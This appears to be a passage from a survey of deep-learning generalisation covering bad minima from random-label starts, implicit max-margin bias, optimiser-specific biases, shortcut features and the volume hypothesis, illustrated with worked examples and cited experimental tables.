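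### Starting from a bad place

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made ordinary training end at bad minima by changing only where it starts. It would be trivial to start at a bad minimum and stay there, so they built their starting points without using the true labels:

1. Make R copies of every training image, and set a random N% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
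2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train the network from ordinary random weights until it fits all these labels, or until it stops improving.

Liu and colleagues first trained the network on copies of each photograph. Copies of the same photograph usually had different labels, so the network had to draw boundaries between nearly identical images. They then used the resulting weights as a bad starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

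Two well-separated clouds of 50 points each illustrate the effect. Training that starts from random weights finds a boundary with close to the largest possible margin. If it starts from weights that fit random labels, the final boundary still classifies every point correctly, but it is contorted and passes close to many of them.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained four image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CINIC-10 (90,000 training images) and about 123,000 shrunken images from ImageNet. They repeated every setup five times. Plain stochastic gradient descent nearly always reached 100% training accuracy from either start, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower from the bad start. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100 and comparatively small for DenseNet40.

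The full recipe that practitioners use gave nearly the same test accuracy from both starts. It adds three things to plain training:

- data augmentation, here random crops and flips of the training images;
- an L2 penalty on the weights, also called weight decay;
- momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one.

Liu and colleagues tried all eight combinations with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

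| Added to plain training | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
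| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Using more randomly labelled copies of each image further lowered the test accuracy of plain training but did not affect that of the full recipe. Networks that plain training reached from a bad start were also easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of a small margin.

### How a penalty moves a bad fit

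With squared error, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the error on that example, so every contribution is zero once the network fits all the examples exactly. The random choice of batches in stochastic gradient descent can't move the network away from such a fit, because every batch also has zero gradient. For this reason, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, describe ordinary minibatch training as stuck at any poor global minimum. With cross-entropy, the gradient becomes very small but never reaches zero.

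The two-weight classifier shows how a penalty changes this. With squared error on the score, its loss is (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)². The weights (−3, 2) fit the training data exactly, since −3 + 2·2 = 1. Gradient descent that starts there never moves them. But they give the new point (1, 0) a score of −3, although its intended label is +1. By the measure in the earlier table, this boundary contradicts the intended rule 81% of the time.

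Adding the penalty λ·(w1² + w2²) adds 2λ·(w1, w2) to the gradient. This term is non-zero everywhere except at the origin, so (−3, 2) is no longer a resting point. To see where the weights go, split them into two parts at right angles:

(−3, 2) = (0.2, 0.4) + (−3.2, 1.6)

The first part fits the data. The second contributes −3.2 + 2·1.6 = 0 to the training score, so fitting the data does not change it, while the penalty multiplies it by 1 − 2hλ at every update, where h is the step size. The second part therefore shrinks to zero, and the weights move almost exactly along the line of perfect fits to the single minimum that the penalty creates, which is close to (0.2, 0.4) when λ is small.

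With h = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the label for (1, 0) becomes correct after about 1,390 updates. Halving the penalty would roughly double that number. Even a very small penalty moves the weights to the same point, because the training loss is constant along the line.

The new boundary is the one in the 35% row of the earlier table, so it is better than the old one but still mislabels (1, −2). The penalty has removed only the part of the weights that was not needed to fit the data.

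A rough calculation suggests that this process was fast enough to matter in ResNet18. Liu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and a step size of 0.1 for the first 150 passes through CIFAR-10, or about 58,700 updates. If the penalty adds 0.0005 times the weights to the gradient, as is standard in the software they used, any part of the weights that the data do not affect shrinks to about 5% of its original size over those updates. This is consistent with the large but incomplete recovery under the L2 penalty alone, which varied a good deal between runs. A real network is not linear, so the estimate shows only that there was enough time for this process to matter.

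### What augmentation adds

Augmentation changes the loss landscape by adding terms for altered copies of the training examples, each with its original label. Weights that fit the originals but not the copies now have a positive loss and usually a non-zero gradient, so they are no longer global minima. This is especially likely to happen to weights that produce a contorted boundary close to the training images, because a slightly shifted copy can fall on the wrong side.

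The effect of augmentation depends on how the copies differ from the originals. In the two-weight classifier, suppose someone knows that x2 is irrelevant and adds the copy (1, 1) of the example (1, 2), again with label +1. The bad weights (−3, 2) give this copy a score of −1, so they no longer fit the data. An exact fit now requires both w1 + 2·w2 = 1 and w1 + w2 = 1, and only the intended rule, (1, 0), satisfies both.

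Changing x1 instead has the opposite effect. The copy (2, 2) also has the correct label, +1, but the requirements become w1 + 2·w2 = 1 and 2·w1 + 2·w2 = 1. Their only solution is (0, 0.5), which relies entirely on the shortcut. The classifier ignores x1 because it must give the same score at two values of x1.

Random noise on both features favours neither. If its average is zero and its variance is v in each feature, independently, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies gives

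(w1 + 2·w2 − 1)² + v·(w1² + w2²).

This is exactly the L2 penalty with λ = v, so it leads to the same boundary.

Augmentation supplies information that the labels lack, but only what its designer already knows. Random crops and flips encode the assumption that an object's class does not depend on its position or the direction it faces. Adding a real example in which the two features predict different labels does not require knowing in advance which feature is irrelevant.

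Such assumptions can improve test accuracy more than a general preference for small weights. On ImageNet with true labels, Zhang and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 59.8% without explicit regularisation, 67.2% with an L2 penalty alone and 73.0% with augmentation alone. Combining augmentation with an L2 penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 77.8%.

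### Distance travelled and the role of momentum

Liu and colleagues argue that their full recipe drives the weights far from the bad start, while plain training stops at a nearby fit. They measure distance as

‖W_start − W_end‖ / ‖W_end‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the distance from the bad start is 0.21 for plain training and 12.4 for the full recipe, a factor of 60.

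Most of this factor comes from dividing by the size of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. By the triangle inequality, a distance of 12.4 means the starting weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times as large as the final ones. Dividing by the size of the starting weights instead gives a distance of 0.93 to 1.09 for the full recipe and 0.17 to 0.26 for plain training. The full recipe still moves the weights further, but by a factor of roughly four to six.

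Even that movement may overstate how much the classifier changed. Shrinking the weights almost to zero would by itself give a distance of about 1 on the corrected scale, but in a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundary. The test accuracies are much better evidence of escape than the distances.

Good fits are also no closer to ordinary starting points than bad ones. From random weights, plain training moves the weights a distance of 0.95 to fit the true labels and 0.87 to fit random labels.

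The result for momentum is harder to reconcile with the claim that penalties and augmentation are what overcome a bad start. Momentum does not change the loss landscape, yet adding it alone reduces the gap from 28.8 points to 0.2. Liu and colleagues write that no single addition reaches the accuracy of a random start, but the gap that remains with momentum is within the variation between runs.

One possible explanation is step size. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, a steady gradient contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its own size to the movement of the weights. Liu and colleagues report one step-size schedule for CIFAR, so their runs with momentum probably took steps effectively about ten times larger than those without. They acknowledge that very large steps might help plain training escape a bad start, and chose standard schedules to avoid this. The ablation does not include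 a run without momentum and with steps ten times larger, which would have tested whether larger steps had this effect anyway.

### Repeats, other remedies and ordinary starts

Damian and colleagues used the same recipe with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and obtained a bad minimum with 48% test accuracy. They then trained from it without augmentation or weight decay, but flipped each label with probability 0.2 whenever it was used, which keeps the gradient noisy even at a perfect fit. Test accuracy rose to within 1% of what plain training achieves from random weights. In their analysis, label noise acts like an added penalty on sharpness, and momentum of 0.9 makes that penalty ten times stronger. So training can remove a bad fit without an explicit penalty, as long as something keeps moving the weights after the training error reaches zero.

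*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) repeated the comparison using a method that trains networks on deliberately perturbed images. As Liu and colleagues had found, plain training did worse from the bad start. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues measured a network's Boolean mean dimension, which is roughly the number of inputs that interact to determine its output. It tends to be higher for networks trained from a bad start.

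Pretraining on random labels does not always hurt, however. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) pretrained VGG16 networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then trained them on different CIFAR-10 images. The pretraining helped or hurt depending on the settings. The paper attributes the harm to the later layers, which become specialised to the random task. Liu and colleagues first trained on several copies of each image with conflicting labels and then trained on the same images again, so their procedure may be unusually damaging.

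Training also does not normally start this way. In five plain runs from random weights, ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 84.8% ± 0.2 points. The bad-start experiment shows that plain training cannot reliably escape a bad region, but ordinary random weights do not seem to start it in one.

This difference in starting points reconciles Liu and colleagues' conclusion that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation error. The L2 penalty alone adds 27 points to ResNet18's test accuracy from the bad start, but 2.5 from a random start. It adds 0.3 points for the small Inception network, which also started from random weights. A penalty also does not prevent a network from memorising random labels. With an L2 penalty and dropout, the larger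 Inception network still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels.

Most of ResNet18's improvement over guessing comes from plain training. From a random start, training with no L2 penalty or augmentation reaches a test error of 15.2%, compared with 90% for guessing. Adding both cuts the remaining error by about two-thirds, to 5.3%.

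## What gradient descent prefers, and when it prefers a shortcut

The training loss cannot explain why plain training from ordinary starting weights generalises so well, because the loss is equally low for solutions that generalise well and solutions that generalise badly. The explanation has to involve the path gradient descent takes. An algorithm has an implicit bias if, without any explicit penalty, it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. For linear classifiers, mathematicians know exactly which boundary gradient descent approaches.

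### The boundary with the largest margin

Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent trains it with the two-class cross-entropy (logistic) loss, log(1 + e^(−y·s)). Scaling up weights that separate the examples always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The decision boundary depends only on their direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. After t updates with a small enough fixed step size, the weights are

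w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which y·s is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the shortest vector that keeps every score at 1 or more has the largest margin.

The reason is that examples contribute unequally to the gradient, and more so as the weights grow. Each example moves the weights towards y·x with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(y·s)), which is close to e^(−y·s) when y·s is large. If two correctly classified examples have scores of 2 and 5, the first contributes about 18 times as strongly as the second. If the weights double, the scores become 4 and 10, and the ratio rises to about 400. If they double again, it is over 160,000.

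As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore supply almost the whole gradient. The weights become a sum of these examples with non-negative coefficients, and the starting weights become negligible. Soudry and colleagues note that these are exactly the conditions that identify the maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine.

The argument needs a loss that falls off exponentially. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the result holds for many losses with fast-falling tails and fails for those with heavier tails. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) reports that large constant steps lead to the same direction in logistic regression. In networks, however, the step size can affect which features are learned.

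### How slowly the boundary turns

The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of updates.

The two-weight classifier shows how slow this is. Both training examples move the weights along (1, 2), and from the bad fit (−3, 2) the weights must move by more than three times (1, 2) before the classifier labels the point (1, 0) correctly. By then the training score has risen from 1 to 16 and the loss has fallen to about 0.0000001. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 18 million updates. With squared error and a small L2 penalty, the same correction took about 1,390 updates.

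In theory, then, the starting point does not affect the final boundary, but a practical training run can stop long before the starting point's influence has gone. Nacson and colleagues prove that, for linear models with an exponential loss, convergence is much faster, at a rate of log(t)/√t, if the step size grows to compensate for the vanishing gradient.

Soudry and colleagues use the slow turn to explain why practitioners keep training after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. This kind of network applies the same small filters across an image.

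| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation error fell while the validation loss more than doubled, and the theory explains both. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident about every example, including those it still gets wrong, so the loss on those keeps rising. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training. The table is weaker evidence that long training improves the boundary, since only 0.2 points of the improvement came after pass 400.

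### A large margin can belong to a shortcut

According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), these results can explain why trained classifiers generalise. Gradient descent approaches the largest margin, and standard theorems guarantee that classifiers with large margins do well on new data from the training distribution.

In the running example, ŵ is (0.2, 0.4), so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). The L2 penalty selected the same boundary, which relies mostly on the shortcut and mislabels (1, −2). The table ranks the five classifiers from the first section by margin.

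| Weights (w1, w2) | Margin | Contradicts the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 35% |
| (0, 1), the shortcut alone | 2.00 | 50% |
| (1, 0), the intended rule | 1.00 | 0% |
| (−1, 1) | 0.71 | 75% |
| (3, −1) | 0.32 | 10% |

The intended rule has less than half the largest possible margin, and the classifier that uses x1 backwards has a larger margin than the one that is wrong only 10% of the time. The margin depends on how far apart the examples lie, and x2 separates them more widely than x1 does. If x2 always equals 2·x1, all five classifiers correctly label all new data from the training distribution, so the theorems hold but give no reason to expect the intended rule.

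One more training example changes the answer. Adding the point (1, −2) with its correct label, +1, makes the maximum-margin direction exactly (1, 0).

### What carries over to networks

Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to a single layer of a ReLU network, provided that the other layers stay fixed, the loss goes to zero and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. Training all the layers together needs a different argument.

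The usual one applies to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property. Its decision boundary again depends only on the direction of the weight vector θ, and the maximum-margin problem becomes

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

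In 2019, Lyu and Li showed that when gradient descent trains a homogeneous network, any direction the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the margin-maximization problem. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction does converge for a broad class of such networks. Gronich and Vardi (2026) describe both results in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

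The KKT conditions require θ to be a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of y·f(x; θ) for the examples whose constraint holds with equality. Only the maximum-margin solution meets these conditions for a linear classifier, but a network's constraints are not convex, so a point can meet the conditions without having the largest margin, even among nearby points.

A small change to the two-weight classifier shows the difference. Let the score be u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, so that each input passes through two layers that share a weight. This network is homogeneous of degree 2, and the problem is to minimise ½(u1² + u2²) subject to u1² + 2·u2² ≥ 1. With a coefficient λ, the KKT conditions are u1 = 2λ·u1 and u2 = 4λ·u2. Apart from changes of sign, they have two solutions:

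- u = (1, 0), with λ = 1/2, which is the intended rule;
- u = (0, 0.71), with λ = 1/4, which uses the shortcut alone and has the largest margin.

The theorem allows either, but gradient descent with small steps reaches the first only if u2 starts at exactly zero. From any other start, the shortcut eventually dominates.

### Other optimisers approach other boundaries

Margin is a distance, and different training algorithms correspond to different ways of measuring it. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In the running example, the gradient always points along (1, 2) or in the opposite direction, so gradient descent increases the weights in the direction (1, 2), sign descent in the direction (1, 1), and coordinate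 descent in the direction (0, 1).

Adam, the standard optimiser for deep networks, resembles sign descent. It divides an average of each weight's recent gradients by an estimate of their typical size, so small and large gradients produce steps of similar length. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof that on separable data Adam approaches the largest max-norm margin, where a weight vector's length is the size of its largest entry. For coordinate descent, length is the sum of the entries' sizes.

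Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction of input to one direction of output. The strength of each pattern is called a singular value. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the update to 1. The two-weight classifier's gradient is a single row with one singular value, so Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent here.

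The table shows where each method ends up when it starts from zero weights. The last two columns replace the training point (1, 2) with (2, 1), which makes the intended feature the larger one.

| Method | Direction for (1, 2) | Contradicts the rule | Direction for (2, 1) | Contradicts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 50% | (1, 0) | 0% |
| Gradient descent or Muon | (1, 2) | 35% | (2, 1) | 15% |
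| Sign descent, or Adam without its stability constant | (1, 1) | 25% | (1, 1) | 25% |

The best method in one case is the worst in the other. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that a theorem about an optimiser's bias does not by itself show that the optimiser generalises better, because that depends on the data.

Adam adds a small stability constant, ε, to the denominator of its update to prevent division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this takes when the step size shrinks like 1/t^a, with a between 1/3 and 1. The number of steps before the updates become gradient-like grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm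 margin at that time. The number of steps needed to get closer to the ordinary maximum margin than any max-norm solution does grows as a power of 1/ε itself.

In the running example with PyTorch's default of ε = 10⁻⁸, the switch happens when the weights are about (6.1, 6.1), if it is sudden. For w2 to reach one and a half times w1, the loss must fall to about 5 × 10⁻²², far below what practical training aims for. The later phase also makes this classifier worse, because it moves the boundary from the 25% row of the table towards the 35% row. Fan and Szepesvári note that the change can help or harm, depending on the data.

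Batch size can also change which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the ordinary maximum margin if it processes one example at a time, whereas full-batch Adam favours the max-norm margin.

Gronich and Vardi extend the comparison to homogeneous networks. They prove that, with a shrinking step size, Adam without ε and Muon each approach KKT points of their own margin problem. In Muon's problem, the length of the weights is the largest singular value of any weight matrix. The theorems require a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and assume that the direction of the weights converges.

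The experiment tested the predictions on networks with one hidden layer, which classified 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. Each optimiser ran until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with normalised steps achieved the largest ordinary margin, Adam and a sign-based method achieved the largest max-norm margins, and Muon achieved the largest margin under its own norm. The pattern also appeared with ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. The experiment measured margins, so it does not show which optimiser found the best rule for classifying digits.

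### How an easy feature starves a harder one

In the linear classifier, gradient descent gives both features some weight. Networks can favour one feature much more strongly. The network with squared weights, u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, shows how this happens.

The gradient for u1 is proportional to u1, and the gradient for u2 is proportional to 2·u2, so each weight grows faster as it gets larger, and u2 grows faster than u1. Suppose both start at 0.01. By the time u1 has grown tenfold, to 0.1, u2 has grown a hundredfold, to 1. The network then computes 0.01·x1 + 1·x2, which relies almost entirely on the shortcut. It contradicts the intended rule on nearly half of all directions, compared with 35% for the linear classifier.

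By this time the training score is about 2, and the strength of every example's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12. It keeps falling as u2 grows, so little gradient is left for learning x1, even though x1 would predict the label perfectly. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Once an easy feature fits an example, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so a harder feature that would also fit it develops slowly or not at all.

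Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation, and networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training. "Simple" has no single definition. In this example, the simpler feature is the one with the larger values. If the training point were (2, 1), the same process would leave the network relying almost entirely on the intended feature.

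### Pictures with two perfect clues

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which every training image joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in the first class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the second always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label.

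Shah and colleagues trained a variety of networks on these images, and every one relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the car with a truck did not change the prediction. Larger networks, standard regularisation, training on adversarially altered images and combining several networks all failed to make the models use the photograph.

Whether this is a failure depends on the intended rule, which the training data don't determine. The networks have learned a useless shortcut if the label is supposed to describe the vehicle, but they have correctly ignored an irrelevant photograph if the label is supposed to describe the digit.

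### When simplicity helps

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares an optimiser that has a strong simplicity bias with one that lacks it. The paper starts from known results on two-layer linear networks. When the initial weights are small, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed, because it gives them equal strength in every update.

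They then trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits with a shortcut added, one bright pixel whose position gave away the digit. To find out which feature a network relied on, they tested it on images where the pixel's position matched a different digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

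The result depended on how bright the pixel was. With a faint pixel, the handwriting was the stronger feature, and the simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent kept the network relying on it for longer. With a bright pixel, the shortcut was stronger, and Muon did better because it learned the handwriting at the same time. The comparison used the best accuracy on images without the pixel that each network reached at any point in training. Someone who did not know about the shortcut would have no such images, so they could not choose that point to stop training.

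Simplicity also helps when many tasks share the structure the model is meant to learn. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues connected seven input sources to seven output channels through one shared layer. Every source-output pair was meant to compute the same simple function, but the training data covered only two output channels for each source, 14 of the 49 pairs. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only gradient descent gave the right function on the other 35. Its shared layer had about four significant singular values, as many as the task needed, while simplified Muon's had many more.

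They found a similar difference in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly on −2.

These are small artificial tasks that hide part of the data by design. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not answered the question for large models, which nobody yet knows how to train stably with plain stochastic gradient descent.

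### Shortcuts that are only partly reliable

The shortcuts described so far predict every training label, but many real shortcuts do not. For example, most photographs of boats have a blue background, but some do not, and those exceptions carry information about the intended rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses when a model uses such a shortcut anyway.

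Each input in their setup has two parts, a core feature that determines the label and a spurious feature that is only correlated with the core. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, keep the spurious feature, and calculate the covariance, C, between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the spurious feature, C is zero.

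With more examples than weights and no penalty, linear regression has an average C of exactly zero. Because the two features are not perfectly correlated, the data can identify the correct weights, and only random noise in the labels moves the estimates away from them. With an L2 penalty, the average C is no longer exactly zero.

Suppose the label equals x1, x1 has a variance of 1, and x2 has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 with x1. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives the weights (1, 0). Adding a penalty of λ = 0.1 changes the best weights to about (0.68, 0.14), and C is 0.26. As in the two-weight classifier, the penalty favours x2 because x2 has larger values. C rises to 0.48 at λ = 1. It falls to 0.03 at λ = 100, but only because the penalty has shrunk the whole output almost to zero.

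Bombari and Mondelli bound C for high-dimensional inputs. The bound is larger when the spurious feature varies strongly in a few directions, which is their measure of its simplicity, and smaller when the core feature determines less of the spurious feature. They also prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution will therefore select a model that uses the shortcut.

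A weight penalty can therefore move a network away from a contorted fit, as it did after a bad start, while increasing the network's reliance on a shortcut.

Removing the penalty does not necessarily help a large network. Bombari and Mondelli study a network whose hidden layer has fixed random weights, so that training changes only the outgoing ones. When it has far more hidden units than training examples, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

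2d·μ̃² / (μ1²·n) + 2d·λ / (μ1²·p),

where d is the number of inputs in each feature, n the number of examples, p the number of hidden units and λ the actual penalty. The numbers μ1 and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. The first term remains when λ is zero, so the network can rely on a shortcut without any explicit penalty. In an experiment with 2,000 examples and the common tanh activation, this hidden penalty was about 0.05 and the network used the shortcut. With an almost linear activation it was about 0.005, and C was close to zero. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network also used the shortcut with little or no penalty, both on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

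### Training for further features

If an easy feature takes up the gradient, one remedy is to stop the network from using it and train again. Giving more weight to misclassified examples cannot do this when the shortcut is perfect, because no training example is misclassified. Yunis instead blocks the directions in weight space that an earlier network used most:

1. Train a network normally.
2. Decompose each weight matrix into its singular patterns and record the input directions of the three strongest.
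3. Start again from new random weights, and at every update remove any part of the weights and gradients that lies along a recorded direction.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list and repeat.

The third step replaces each matrix's gradient G with G·(I − V·Vᵀ), where the columns of V are the recorded directions. The method can be used without knowing which feature is the shortcut.

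Yunis tested it on Shah and colleagues' images with a four-layer network, training for 2,000 passes in each round. In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class produced almost 100% errors, and swapping the photograph had no effect. In later rounds the networks depended much less on the digit, and swapping the photograph produced errors on more than 60% of images. The thesis gives this last figure as above 70% in one place and as 60% and above in another.

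Two comparisons suggest that the choice of directions matters. Treating each gradient as one long list of numbers and removing the part that overlapped with earlier networks did not make the network learn the photographs. Training with Muon, which equalises the strengths of the patterns in each update, did not work either. Equalising them was evidently not enough when one feature was as easy as telling 0 from 1 and the other as hard as telling a car from a truck.

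However, the later networks' error on new images rose from round to round, because the method had removed most of the usable signal from the digit and left them with the harder photograph. Their middle layers also contained only slightly more information about the vehicles. When Yunis trained a linear classifier on the middle layers of five networks to tell cars from trucks, its accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The method produces networks that use different features, but someone still has to decide which features belong to the intended rule.

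The method also failed to improve on a simpler one at a larger scale. Yunis trained groups of image classifiers on small ImageNet pictures, then kept them fixed and trained a linear classifier on their combined features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Networks from different random starts | 29.8% |
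| Networks trained with blocked directions | 30.4% |
| Networks trained with a penalty on similar features | 35.7% |

Blocking directions gained only 0.6 points over starting from different random weights. Yunis suggests that a large network can satisfy the constraint by learning the same features in a rearranged form. The method in the last row avoids this by comparing how two networks represent the same batch of images and penalising similar representations. Rearranging the units does not reduce that penalty.

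That penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Groups of models trained from different random starts had a loss of 7.68, and groups trained with the penalty had 7.69. Several variants, including some that rewarded disagreement between the models' predictions, scored between 7.65 and 7.72, with no significant improvement. The penalised models had different internal representations, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained similar. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing how they predicted the next word.

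## Whether good solutions simply take up more room

Under the volume hypothesis, good generalisation comes from the network rather than from the implicit bias of the training algorithm. The hypothesis is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well make up most of the volume, so almost any search that finds a fit will find a good one.

The most direct test replaces gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random until a draw fits every training example. It accepts any draw that fits, so it returns each kind of solution in proportion to its volume.

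Volume does little to explain generalisation in the two-weight classifier. Half of all weight directions fit the two training examples, and guess-and-check returns each of these equally often. The resulting boundary contradicts the intended rule on 37% of inputs on average, and only one fit in five has an error below 10%. Gradient descent does about as badly, at 35%. Volume can explain good generalisation only if good rules take up more room in a network's weight space than bad ones, but in a linear classifier every direction takes up the same room.

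### Two quantities with one name

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a distribution over weights, such as the one that practitioners use to initialise training. It defines the volume of a set of solutions as the probability that a random draw falls in that set, given that the draw fits the data. The volume hypothesis then compares the total volume of the solutions that generalise well with that of the solutions that generalise badly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) also uses total volume, and points out that other papers use "volume" to mean the size of a single low-loss basin.

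Good basins can be larger than bad ones individually but still take up less room in total. If each bad basin is a thousandth the size of each good one, but bad basins are a million times as numerous, the bad basins take up a thousand times as much room, and a random fit is nearly always bad.

An early version of the hypothesis used a third quantity, the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches a given minimum. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from four kinds of random start and reached 79% to 85% test accuracy each time. They inferred that good minima have far larger basins of attraction than bad ones. This inference nearly restates the observation, because a large basin of attraction just means that training often ends at that minimum.

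### Why a random fit could generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that guess-and-check generalises if a random draw has a reasonable chance of matching the rule behind the labels. Let p be the probability that one random draw agrees with that rule on essentially every input from the data distribution. The argument has three steps:

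1. Such a draw always fits the training data, so guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average.
2. The draws do not depend on the training data, so one can imagine making them all in advance. Guess-and-check then amounts to choosing from a fixed list of about 1/p classifiers.
3. A classifier with an error rate of at least ε labels N independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The probability that any bad classifier on the list passes is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p. This is small once N is well above log(1/p)/ε.

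The full theorem gives an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

N > (log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ)) / ε.

The logarithm makes this bound useful. About 250 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence if p is one in a million, and about 2,400 if p is one in 10¹⁰⁰. But the bound covers only the number of examples, and in the second case guess-and-check could need 10¹⁰⁰ draws, which is too many to run.

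### Spare units make room for simple functions

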